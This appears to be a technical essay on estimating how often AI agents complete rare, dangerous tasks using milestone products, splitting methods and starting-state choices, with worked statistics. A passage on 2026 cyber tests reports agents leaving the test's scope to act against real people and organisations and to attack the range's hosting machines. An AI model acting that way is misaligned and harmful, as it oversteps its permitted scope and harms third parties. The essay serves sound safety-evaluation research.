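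The square-root rule is designed to estimate p precisely, so an evaluator with a different goal may need a different rule. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study how to certify that risk is low with the fewest tests when the agent fails every test. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task and completion is rare, the best plan in the limit is to test all milestones equally often.

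### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Simulation specialists have used the same product for decades. In multilevel splitting, they score each simulated path by how close it has come to the rare event and set a series of thresholds on that score. They copy the paths that cross a threshold and let each copy continue independently towards the next one. The estimate of the rare event's probability is the product of the fractions that cross each threshold. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) describes splitting as a way to get an unbiased estimate with much smaller variance than plain sampling.

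*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies a version with fixed thresholds to failures in communication networks. When a path reaches a threshold, the software stores a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to restart there. A companion analysis, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), notes that the product is unbiased if the samples at each level are independent and come from the right distribution.

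The right distribution of starting states is the one the process itself produces. Some runs that reach the second milestone unaided will have left a tidy system and a clear record of what they found, and others a mess. Splitting carries both kinds forward in the proportions in which they occurred. A golden state replaces that distribution with one human-written solution, so the measured pass rate can be too high or too low however many runs the evaluator makes. Højmark and colleagues came closer to splitting in their own experiments. They saved the text of each run that passed a milestone and its number of remaining messages, then started every run at the next milestone from a randomly chosen saved run.

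Sampling the starting states in this way adds variance that the product formula leaves out. Suppose that in the two-milestone example, half of the states that pass the first milestone give a 10% chance of passing the second and the other half give none. The average is still 5%, but only about five of the first 100 runs pass, and all 100 runs at the second milestone start from those five states. If four of the five give no chance of passing, the measured rate at the second milestone will probably be too low. The relative standard error rises from 65% to 78%, and the advantage over 100 end-to-end runs drops from 9.6 to 6.5. Even an unlimited number of runs at the second milestone would leave an error of 62%, because the evaluator would still have only five starting states. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse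 the general case, where the chance of reaching the next threshold depends on where a path crossed the last one. They find that the best thresholds make the resulting extra variance term vanish. For an agent task, that would mean placing milestones where all the successful runs have about the same chance of reaching the next one, such as just after the agent has obtained a working password.

Subset simulation deals with a shortage of distinct states by altering the copies. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes random changes to a sample and accepts or rejects them so that the altered samples still follow the right distribution. Adaptive multilevel splitting, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes it, does the same after discarding the samples below each threshold, and it also sets the thresholds from the scores it observes. According to *Fluctuation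 Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), this method reaches the same variance, with many samples, as fixed thresholds in the best places. Altering copies is difficult with agents. Changing one early command in a run can change everything the computer returned afterwards, so the altered history would no longer be real.

Agents also lack a natural score. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that many events of interest are either true or false, such as whether an agent's tool calls deleted important data, so they don't show whether an unfinished run is getting closer. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual success from the current point, but at the start of the run that probability is p itself, so computing the score would already solve the original problem. Handwritten milestones can serve as a rough substitute.

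Højmark and colleagues suggest weighted ensemble sampling as a possible improvement, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since tried it on single text responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. All the responses start with equal weight. At set points, the software sorts the unfinished responses into bins by some measure of progress, then copies or drops responses until each bin holds about the same number. The responses in each bin share its total weight equally. For example, if seven of eight responses are in an unpromising bin and one is in a promising bin, each bin ends up with four. The unpromising responses then weigh 7/32 each and the promising ones 1/32 each. If two of the promising responses and none of the others end in the rare event, its estimated probability is 2/32.

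Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. For agents, that would be a considerable advantage over the milestone method, because a run that succeeded by an unexpected route would still count with its proper weight. But a bad measure of progress increases the variance. On one story prompt, which led to toxic text about once in 80,000 responses, random bins required more than five times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. Bins based only on the toxicity of the unfinished text required 2.6 times as many. The best measure grouped responses by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later, and it required a little under half as many samples as plain sampling.

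Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events without intermediate levels. They alter the model's weights to make the event more common, sample from the altered model, and multiply each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to alter the model. The two models they tested were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The correction multiplies one ratio per token, so small differences between the original and altered models can accumulate over a long run and make the correction very unstable. This is a serious obstacle for agents that work for hours.

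## The state from which each milestone is started

The milestone method assumes that an agent does as well from a prepared state as from one it reached unaided. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and warn that prepared states may not represent the states an agent reaches by itself.

### What a prepared state contains

Suppose an evaluator wants to start an agent halfway through AutoPenBench's weak-password task, just after it has logged in to the target machine. Peng and colleagues want the evaluator to declare the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives and its budget.

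The environment at the start of a milestone includes an open session on the target machine and any files left by earlier steps. The visible history might be the agent's own commands and their output, an expert's commands, a summary, or nothing at all. The information given to the agent includes the instructions, and an instruction such as "become administrator" reveals the next step, which the agent would have to work out for itself if told only to "read the flag". The budget should be what the agent would have had left at that point. If it has 30 steps for the whole task and usually logs in at step 20, it should start the milestone after login with 10 steps.

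Peng and colleagues treat resetting the environment, clearing the history and revealing a stage's goal as separate interventions, because each changes what the pass rate means. The history can affect performance even when the environment is the same. They cite an experiment in which researchers fixed the format of a model's earlier answers and varied only how many were wrong; the model was more accurate when fewer were wrong. An expert's history contains few mistakes, and that alone may raise the pass rate.

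None of this would matter much if the past stopped mattering at each milestone. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, make that assumption when training agents, and call it the milestone Markov property:

P(later stages | state at the milestone, earlier stages) ≈ P(later stages | state at the milestone).

In a simulated household task, for example, once the agent has picked up an object, its success depends on what it does next and hardly at all on how it found the object. But the Markov property refers to the whole state at that moment, and a milestone fixes only one fact about that state. Two agents may both have logged in, one with a short record of what it did and the other with a long transcript of failed attempts and a service it has crashed. Even if the Markov property held exactly, the evaluator would still need to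 start runs from the right mixture of states.

### Golden and resampled states

A golden state is built from a human-written solution, so it is available even if the agent has never passed the earlier milestones. Every model can start from the same one, which makes models easier to compare. A golden state raises the measured pass rate if it is tidier than anything the agent would have produced, or if the expert's commands hint at what to do next. It lowers the rate if the agent has to use steps to understand someone else's files and methods, or if the expert's record leaves out facts the agent would have learned on the way. Højmark and colleagues saw both overestimates and underestimates in their early experiments.

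Another problem, as Peng and colleagues point out, is that a valid solution to one stage may not fit a later state built from the reference solution. If an agent would have stored its results in a database but the reference solution stores them in text files, the two measured pass rates belong to stages that could never occur in the same run.

A resampled state, taken from one of the agent's own runs, includes the mess the agent usually leaves. If the evaluator saves the state completely and picks at random among the passing runs, the product has no long-run bias. But a single evaluation may have only a few passing runs, and they may be better or worse than usual. Saving a state completely can also be hard. If the evaluator restores the transcript but not a login session it mentions, the agent starts with false information about its situation.

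Resampled states can also cancel the error introduced when a milestone's test wrongly accepts failures. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a true pass rate of 20%, and the first test accepts 5% of failures while the second is always correct. The measured rate at the first milestone is 24%. From a golden state, the agent passes the second milestone 20% of the time, so the product is 4.8% instead of the true 4%. With resampled states, one in six starting states comes from a run that actually failed the first milestone. If those runs cannot complete the task, the measured rate at the second milestone falls to 16.7%, and the product is 4%, the true value. Wrong rejections do not cancel in this way, because rejected runs never supply starting states.

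### A task on which the two kinds of state disagreed

One of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used shows how much the two estimates can differ. The agent, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. The task had two milestones, and the agent passed the first in 7 of 100 runs. Højmark and colleagues then ran the agent 100 times on the second milestone, starting each run from one of those seven successes, chosen at random, so each success served as a starting state about 14 times.

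The resulting estimate was 0.1%, while the agent's end-to-end success rate was 1%, counting only runs that passed both milestones in order. Under that strict count, this was the only one of the ten tasks where the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate excluded the end-to-end rate. Even a 99.99% interval excluded it. Højmark and colleagues looked at the seven passing runs, and all of the solutions seemed poor. When they repeated the second milestone from a golden state, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

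Judging by the published figures, the agent probably failed all 100 runs at the second milestone when it started from its own earlier work. Højmark and colleagues reported the mean of the Bayesian version of the estimate, which adds one pass and one failure to the record at each milestone. With 7 passes in 100 runs at the first milestone and none in 100 at the second, that mean is 8/102 × 1/102, or 0.08%, which rounds to 0.1%. A single pass at the second milestone would have given 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%. If the agent did fail every run, the plain product of the pass rates would have been zero. The 4.3% estimate from the golden state implies about 55 passes in 100 runs.

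The end-to-end rate of 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from one success in 100 runs. Its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both estimates. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of starting state changed the estimate by a factor of about 40, but it gives much weaker evidence about which estimate was closer to the true rate.

If the true end-to-end rate was 1%, the agent passed the second milestone in about one in seven of the runs that reached it. This would happen if, for example, a quarter of the runs that pass the first milestone leave good work, from which the agent succeeds 55% of the time, and the rest leave bad work, from which it never succeeds. The average success rate would then be 14%, and 7% × 14% is about 1%. The chance that all seven saved runs contain bad work would be 0.75^7, or 13%. The resampled estimate would be far too low in this evaluation,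 though right on average over many. The golden estimate would be about four times too high every time.

More runs at the second milestone would not have helped, because they would have started from the same seven states. In the same model, the evaluator would need 11 saved runs for a 95% chance that at least one is good. At a 7% pass rate, getting 11 takes about 157 runs at the first milestone.

The narrow interval around the low estimate has the same cause. The Bayesian calculation treated the 100 failures at the second milestone as independent, although they came from only seven starting states. If the outcome depended entirely on the starting state, the 100 failures would count as only seven, and the upper end of the interval would be about 3% instead of 0.3%. The interval would then easily include the end-to-end rate.

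### Clean and inherited code

Larger comparisons of this kind exist for coding agents. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, with 304 bugs in all, usually three to a chain. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping parts of the code. In one mode, the evaluators reset the project before each bug and applied the developers' fixes for all the earlier ones, creating a golden state. In another, they left the agent's own fixes in place and restarted only the conversation. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing long conversations, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the golden state and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier fixes.

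The first bug in a chain has no earlier fixes, so both modes should give the same result there, and the averages across the models are close, at 55% and 56%. On the third bug, the average is 22% when the agent starts from its own code and 65% when it starts from correct code, so the later bugs are no harder in themselves.

Most of the damage seems to come from incomplete fixes. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had left out a needed change about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, an agent wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but never edited the faulty file. It then failed to fix the third bug, which it had fixed when it started from correct code.

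In a third mode, the agent kept its conversation as well as its code. The average rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%, but GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. A prepared state that leaves out the agent's own transcript may therefore disadvantage some models but not others.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, Jin and colleagues report that 318 of 663 failures on later bugs, in one configuration, were on bugs that the same system had fixed from correct code, and they attribute these failures to the inherited state. This attributes too much to the state, because an agent with a 60% chance of fixing a bug will often fail once and succeed once from an identical state. Second, the paper's appendix breaks down the same averages by source of the bugs, and the drop from correct code to the agent's own is between 2 and 10 percentage points for every source. No weighting of those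 drops can produce the overall drop of 22 points, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or the two sets describe different runs. In both sets, agents do worse on code they have changed themselves.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on larger pieces of work. It divides the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the project's official code. When they worked through the milestones on one evolving copy of the code, the best of 15 combinations of model and scaffold scored 38.03%. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

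These scores are not pass rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, and precision, which falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is (fixed + 1)/(fixed + broken + 1). An agent that fixes 9 of 10 required tests and breaks 10 old ones has a recall of 90%, a precision of 50% and a score of 64%, although it has not completed the milestone. When agents worked continuously, the best one fully completed 13.37% of milestones. The agents kept adding features as the project grew, but the tests they had broken accumulated and carried over into later milestones.

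Neither pair of headline figures compares a product of milestone pass rates with an end-to-end rate. The 80% in SWE-Milestone is an average over milestones. The projects average 14 milestones each, and an agent with an 80% pass rate at each of 14 would complete all of them 0.8^14, or 4.4%, of the time. The milestones also form a branching graph in which some can be done in parallel, so there is no single chain of pass rates to multiply.

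In both studies, agents carried on after failing a stage. The milestone method measures the third stage only for runs that have passed the first two, whereas the 36.5% in ChainSWE includes third bugs that agents attempted after two failed fixes. The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug is a fairer comparison. This share averaged 20.0% when agents started each bug from correct code. Because each bug was run separately, that figure estimates the product of the pass rates within each chain, averaged over chains. The share was 17.0% when agents continued from their own code, which is the end-to-end rate. On this measure, starting from golden states overestimates success by less than a fifth, and much of the larger gap comes from chains in which an earlier fix had already failed.

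Even this comparison comes from software maintenance, where agents were given each bug report in turn and never had to find the next step themselves. No comparable study has established the size of the effect in dangerous-capability tasks. If a later stage of a network attack needs only a working password from the earlier stages, untidy work in those stages might do little harm. On a monitored network, though, careless early steps could raise an alarm that a golden state would not include.

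### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of the gap between a prediction from separate stages and the result of full runs. They call it the horizon residual:

Γ = log(P_expected / P_observed).

The logarithm is natural, so its unit is the nat. P_expected is the product of the pass rates q_i measured from prepared states, and P_observed is the end-to-end success rate. A positive residual means the agent succeeds less often in full runs than expected from its pass rates on the separate stages, and a negative one means it succeeds more often.

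The paper's example is a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted rate for all four is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the number of repairs would be enough to explain an end-to-end rate of 41%. If the agent completes the whole task only 10% of the time, the prediction is about four times too high, and the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats.

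If the evaluator also records milestones in the end-to-end runs, the residual can be divided among the stages. Let r_i be the pass rate at stage i among the full runs that passed all the earlier stages. Then

Γ = log(q_1/r_1) + log(q_2/r_2) + … + log(q_k/r_k).

Peng and colleagues suppose that the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The pass rates in the full runs are then about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72%, compared with 80% from prepared states. The third repair has the largest drop, but the cause may lie in an earlier repair. For instance, a careless first repair may do no harm until the third one needs the same file.

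The residual is only as reliable as the less certain of the two rates. With m_i runs at each stage and m_0 end-to-end runs, all independent, its variance is approximately

Var(Γ) ≈ (1 − q_1)/(m_1 q_1) + … + (1 − q_k)/(m_k q_k) + (1 − P_observed)/(m_0 P_observed).

With 100 runs at each of the four repairs and 100 end-to-end runs, the stages contribute 0.01 to the residual's variance and the end-to-end runs contribute 0.09. The standard deviation is 0.32, and a 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.8 to 2.0 nats, so the prediction could be too high by a factor of about two to nearly eight. If the end-to-end rate were 1%, the end-to-end runs would contribute 0.99, and if no run succeeded, the logarithm of the observed rate would not be finite. This severely limits the residual's use in dangerous-capability evaluations, because evaluators turn to milestones when end-to-end successes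 are too rare to count.

The formula also assumes independence, which fails if the same tasks or saved states appear in several of the estimates. Peng and colleagues expect the estimates from prepared states and from full runs to vary together. This makes the formula overstate the variance, because it is the variance of a difference of two logarithms, although they conclude that the formula understates it. Shared variation among the stage estimates does make the formula understate the variance. They recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, which accounts for both effects.

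On the program-modification task, the residual is −2.3 nats (log(0.1/1)) with resampled states and +1.5 nats (log(4.3/1)) with a golden state. Peng and colleagues anticipate that two reasonable ways of preparing states could give residuals with opposite signs. They say the evaluator should then report the range and draw no conclusion about whether long runs help or hurt. For the complete chains in ChainSWE, the residual is 0.16 nats (log(20/17)).

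### A hidden common cause

Even perfectly realistic files and transcripts can leave out something that affects a whole run. Suppose an agent has to pass four steps, and a hidden factor set at the start of each run gives it a 90% chance of passing each step in half of its runs and a 10% chance in the other half. If the evaluator starts fresh runs at each step and the hidden factor is drawn anew, the average pass rate is 50% at every step, and multiplying the four rates gives an estimated end-to-end rate of 0.5^4, or 6%. The true end-to-end rate is the average of 0.9^4 and 0.1^4, which is 33%.

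The product is too low because most end-to-end runs that pass the first step are good ones. Of every 100 runs, 45 good ones and 5 bad ones pass it, so 90% of the runs that reach the second step are good.

| Step | Pass rate from fresh starts | Pass rate in end-to-end runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |

The horizon residual here is −1.66 nats. The same kind of error occurs for any mixture of runs in which each run has one pass rate for all its steps, because the average of the fourth powers is never smaller than the fourth power of the average. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) expect such mixtures to be common, arguing that an agent's errors are positively correlated across steps because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

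Resampling solves the problem only if the saved state includes the hidden factor. If the factor is the agent's first reading of the instructions, the transcript records it. An evaluator who saves the transcripts of passing runs will then start the second step from good states 90% of the time, measure a pass rate of about 82%, and reach a final estimate of 33%. If the factor is instead a tool missing from half of the virtual machines, and the evaluator restores each transcript on a newly built machine, the tool is again present or missing at random, and the estimate falls back to 6%. A golden state that always includes the tool would give 0.5 × 0.9^3, or 36%, which is slightly too high.

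A hidden factor can also make the product too high if it helps with one step and hurts with another. Suppose half of the runs are hasty, passing the first of two steps 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the other half are careful, with these rates reversed. With fresh starts, the average pass rate is 50% at each step, so the product is 25%, but every full run has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of success.

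An evaluator can look for a factor in the saved states by grouping the later runs by starting state, since large differences between the groups mean that the starting state matters. A factor that the saved states leave out shows up only in end-to-end runs. In the four-step example, about 10 of 20 such runs reach the second step, and about 8 of those pass it. If the true pass rate were 50%, 8 or more of 10 would pass only about 5% of the time. Twenty runs are enough for this check because half of them pass the first step. At a 7% pass rate, as in the program-modification task, it would take about 140 runs to get 10 to the second milestone.

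## Solutions that the milestones leave out

An agent can often complete a task without passing the evaluator's milestones in the evaluator's order. Its end-to-end success rate therefore has two parts:

p = P(success through all the milestones in order) + P(success in any other way).

The milestone method estimates only the probability that the agent completes the task through the milestones. Better prepared states, perfect tests and more runs make that estimate more accurate, but they don't add the probability that the agent completes the task another way. A safety decision depends on the sum of the two probabilities, because a harmful task does the same damage whichever way the agent completes it.

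### Ten tasks graded in two ways

The 2024 experiment by Højmark and colleagues seems to be the only direct measurement of what the milestones leave out. Its ten tasks were short exercises in arithmetic, programming and puzzle-solving, several of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six and GPT-3.5-turbo four. Within each task, every subtask was supposed to depend on the result of the previous one, which should favour the milestone method. The agent made 100 end-to-end runs per task, with at most 30 messages each, and 100 runs at each milestone from resampled states.

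The researchers graded every end-to-end run in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table gives the results in percent.

| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | End-to-end, strict | End-to-end, outcome |
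|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39 | 48 | 46 | 79 |
| Freon volume (2) | 56 | 65 | 58 | 91 |
| Food sales (2) | 77 | 84 | 73 | 95 |
| Secret Santa (3) | 32 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| Debugging (2) | 36 | 45 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace (2) | 18 | 23 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 67 | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Program modification (2) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 25 | 33 | 27 | 29 |
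| Repeated doubling (8) | 95 | 97 | 96 | 96 |

Under strict grading, the end-to-end rate fell within the interval around the milestone estimate for nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the program-modification task, which had seven poor starting states. Under outcome grading, the rate fell within the interval for only three tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for the other seven.

The count of seven is uncertain because the end-to-end rates are estimates too. The Collatz task would have fallen inside its interval with one fewer success in 100, and the marathon pace task with two fewer. The scavenger hunt, freon and food-sales tasks fell outside their intervals by far more than chance could explain.

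Comparing strict and outcome grading of the same runs avoids this problem. Across all ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 runs ended with the right answer, and 121 of those (21%) had failed at least one milestone under the strict rule. The average success rate over the tasks was 44% by the milestone method, 46% under strict grading and 58% under outcome grading. Of the 14-point gap between the milestone method and outcome grading, about 12 points therefore come from successes that the milestone chain does not count, and about 2 from the prepared states.

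The agents left the chain even though their instructions described it. Højmark and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, and it told the agents to submit each intermediate value. Agents without such instructions might leave the chain more often.

These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison with agents from 2025 or 2026. A more capable agent may know more ways to reach a goal, which would increase the part that the milestones miss, but it may also follow submission instructions more reliably, which would reduce it.

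### Four ways to miss a success

Sometimes the agent does the right things in a different order from the milestones. In the "Build product" task of Phuong and colleagues, the second milestone was signing up for an online data service and the third was installing Flask, a package for building websites. An agent could install Flask first. If the evaluator ends the attempt at that point, or the agent runs out of steps for the stage, the run counts as a failure. If three milestones are independent and agents have no preferred order, a fixed list matches one of the six possible orders.

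An agent can sometimes skip a milestone and still solve the task. One of the ten tasks had a subtask with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier work could still guess correctly one time in 12. Suppose an agent passes the first milestone in 20% of runs and finishes the task in half of those. The milestone method estimates a success rate of 10%. If the agent guesses whenever it fails the first milestone, it succeeds in another 0.8 × 1/12, or 6.7%, of runs, so the true rate is nearly 17%.

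An agent may also use an approach that the evaluator did not foresee. In one of the calculations, Højmark and colleagues expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Mathematics offers some further evidence that models rarely retrace a prescribed solution. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the answers to prescribed intermediate steps appeared in four models' unaided attempts at the whole problem 9.4–12.5% of the time, excluding answers already in the problem statement. The attempts included failed ones, and a model can use a result without writing it down, so the figure does not measure the share of successes by other routes.

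Evaluators who take milestones from published solutions are likely to miss other approaches. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took their milestones from public write-ups of ten hacking exercises. They warn that a write-up may omit steps, merge several actions into one or describe only one of several routes. They describe each exercise as having a single solution path, and their graders found no such cases in 60 logs. But no agent had completed any of the ten exercises in preliminary tests, and runs that stop short of the end are unlikely to reveal a second route to it.

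Finally, the agent may pass a milestone without the grader recording it. It may forget to submit a value, use the wrong syntax, or do the reasoning without writing it out. Unrecorded milestones could explain much of the gap in the scavenger hunt, where each puzzle leads to the next file. If the last of the five milestones is the final answer, an agent that spoiled one in eight of the other four submissions would drop from 79% to 46% even though it always followed the intended route. Højmark and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by cause, so the 121 successes cannot all count as evidence of alternative routes.

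### Agents that left the intended path in 2026

Recent cyber tests provide better evidence that agents look for routes nobody planned. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent that could not reach its intended targets turned to the infrastructure hosting the range.

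These cases show that agents attempt unplanned routes, but not that they complete tasks that way. The most serious attempts in AISI's runs failed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. However, some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

An evaluator also has to decide which unplanned routes should count. Success through the machines that host the test is weak evidence of danger to a real company, because the company's network does not include those machines. Deceiving people is more relevant, since a real attacker could do it too and would have no reason to avoid it.

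The choice can change a result greatly. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in Minecraft, where a standard command for mining diamonds can locate ore that the agent has never seen. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76–94% of runs with such commands, but in 32–40% when the commands could use only what the agent had seen or touched. An outcome check alone would have accepted both sets of successes, although the software had done the searching in the first set.

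### When an underestimate does harm

If the prepared states are fair and the tests are sound, other routes can only add to the agent's chances, so milestone scoring estimates a lower bound on p. This is useful for showing that an agent has a capability, but a developer who wants to rule the capability out needs an upper bound. An underestimate may lead to the release of a system that can do the harm, whereas an overestimate may only lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release.

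When milestones leave out some solutions, more runs can make the estimate more misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds through three milestones 0.8% of the time and by other routes 1.2% of the time, so its true success rate is 2%. A developer will release the model if the rate is below 1.5%. If the developer does 20 runs at each milestone and sees the expected number of passes, an approximate 95% interval is 0.2% to 3.6%. This includes the true rate, so the developer cannot rule out a dangerous one. With 1,000 runs at each milestone, the interval shrinks to between about 0.65% and 1.0%, and the developer would release the model with great confidence even though its true rate is above the threshold.

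Other ways of estimating rare events carry the same danger. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) compared several methods in three simulated environments. In two of them, one method had almost no variance and heavily underestimated the probability of the rare event. In the third, a different method's estimates were about ten times too low, yet varied less than those of the other methods. The paper warns that such underestimates could lead people to deploy systems they trust too much.

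End-to-end runs also produce large errors. In the example, 100 end-to-end runs have a relative standard error of 70%. With 100 runs at each milestone, the typical error of the milestone estimate, including bias, is about 62% of the true rate, which makes it slightly more accurate. This is a fair argument for using the milestone method to compare models or track progress, but for ruling out a capability, the interval matters more than the estimate. If all 100 end-to-end runs fail, the one-sided 97.5% upper limit is 3.6%, so the interval still includes the true rate of 2%. The interval around the milestone estimate accounts for chance but not for routes missing from the list.

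Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explicitly assume in their risk bounds that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route. They say the main risk of their work is that people could use such bounds as unconditional safety claims.

### Tasks with only one route

The simplest remedy is to use the milestone method only on tasks with one plausible route, such as the Bitcoin-wallet task. This works when the evaluator is right about the route. In the repeated-doubling task, where the agent submits 1 and keeps doubling it, all 96 successful runs passed every milestone. In the Collatz and Fibonacci tasks, only 5% and 7% of successful runs failed at least one milestone.

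But Højmark and colleagues had chosen all ten tasks for being sequential, and the share was 23% for food sales, 36% for freon volume and 42% for the scavenger hunt. Two of those three tasks had only two milestones. Experienced evaluators thus misjudged how much their own short tasks would restrict an agent's route, and they would probably do worse with a task that involves attacking a whole network. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This should remove one cause of out-of-scope behaviour, but a task that passes the check can still have other solutions.

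An evaluator can also force the order, for example by hiding in each stage a random code that the agent needs to open the next. This design ensures that nearly every solution passes through all the milestones. However, it makes the task less realistic, since a real network has no such codes, and the measured success rate may be far lower than it would be without them.

### Branching milestones

If a task has several known routes, Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. They did not need to do this themselves. Their recommendation concerns progress scores, but an evaluator can extend it to estimating p.

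Suppose the agent can reach the goal through either of two intermediate results, A and B. From the start, it reaches A first in 20% of runs and B first in 10%. From A, it goes straight to the goal 20% of the time and moves to B 10% of the time. From B, it reaches the goal 30% of the time. The estimate adds up the routes:

- through A alone: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%
- through A and then B: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%
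- through B alone: 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

The total is 7.6%, nearly twice the 4% that a single chain through A would give. Each run has to belong to exactly one route, or the sum counts some successes twice. The agent's chances at B must also be the same whether or not it came through A. If they differ, the evaluator has to test B from both kinds of starting state.

Such graphs grow quickly. Ten results that can come in any order give 1,024 possible sets of completed results, and each set could need its own prepared state. A graph also leaves out any route that nobody thought of.

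When a run misses the next milestone, the evaluator can let it continue with the full remaining budget instead of stopping it, and check whether it reaches the goal anyway. This removes the bias from leaving out other solutions, but milestones reduce the variance only for the routes they cover, so the estimate for the other routes is still noisy when successes are rare. If 1.2% of runs succeed without the first milestone, 100 runs from the start will contain about one such success, and the relative standard error for that part of the estimate is 91%.

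### Checking the outcome as well

A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to make some end-to-end runs, grade them by outcome, and check whether the successful runs passed the milestones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which concerns agents' confidence in their own success, gives a reason to rely on outcomes. A long task has many valid paths, so several actions may be correct at each step, and only the final result is a sound label.

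In the freon task, 33 of 100 runs reached the right answer without passing the strict test. Just ten end-to-end runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one such run, so this check would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The check is much less reliable when success is rare. If unlisted successes occur at a rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing one is 11% in ten runs and 70% in 100. Even if 100 runs contain none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3%, which is higher than the total true success rate in the earlier example.

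Runs that only partly succeed also provide data. Yi and colleagues score an agent by the most advanced of 22 milestones it has reached, so an agent loses no credit for skipping a prerequisite. An evaluator who records milestones this way can look for runs that reached a later milestone without an earlier one. A single verified case proves that the earlier milestone was not necessary, even if no run completes the task. The check cannot detect a route that avoids all the milestones.

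### Weighted ensembles

Weighted ensemble sampling could use milestones to choose which unfinished runs to copy, but not to decide what counts as success. Solutions that the milestones leave out would then not bias the estimate.

The weighted ensemble method also helps when the evaluator recognises a new kind of success only after the test. Liu and colleagues generated stories with a small language model, then lowered the toxicity threshold for the rare event, which made the event 6.6 times as common. When they rescored the old samples, the weighted ensemble's estimates were within 1–14% of the reference value. Estimates from two methods that had steered the model towards the original event were about 60% too low. Agent evaluators could likewise rescore saved runs after discovering a valid solution that the grader had rejected.

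An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a single evaluation. Suppose the evaluator keeps 100 runs going and sorts them by the number of milestones passed, from none to three, with 25 runs in each group. The group with no milestones represents 80% of the total probability, and each of its runs has a 1.5% chance of reaching the goal by an unlisted route. Those routes therefore contribute 0.8 × 1.5%, or 1.2%, to p. But in 69% of evaluations none of the 25 runs succeeds, and the estimated contribution is zero. Plain sampling with 100 runs would miss these routes in only 30% of evaluations. Using milestones to guide the copying makes the listed routes easier to measure, but it also makes an evaluation more likely to miss the unlisted ones.

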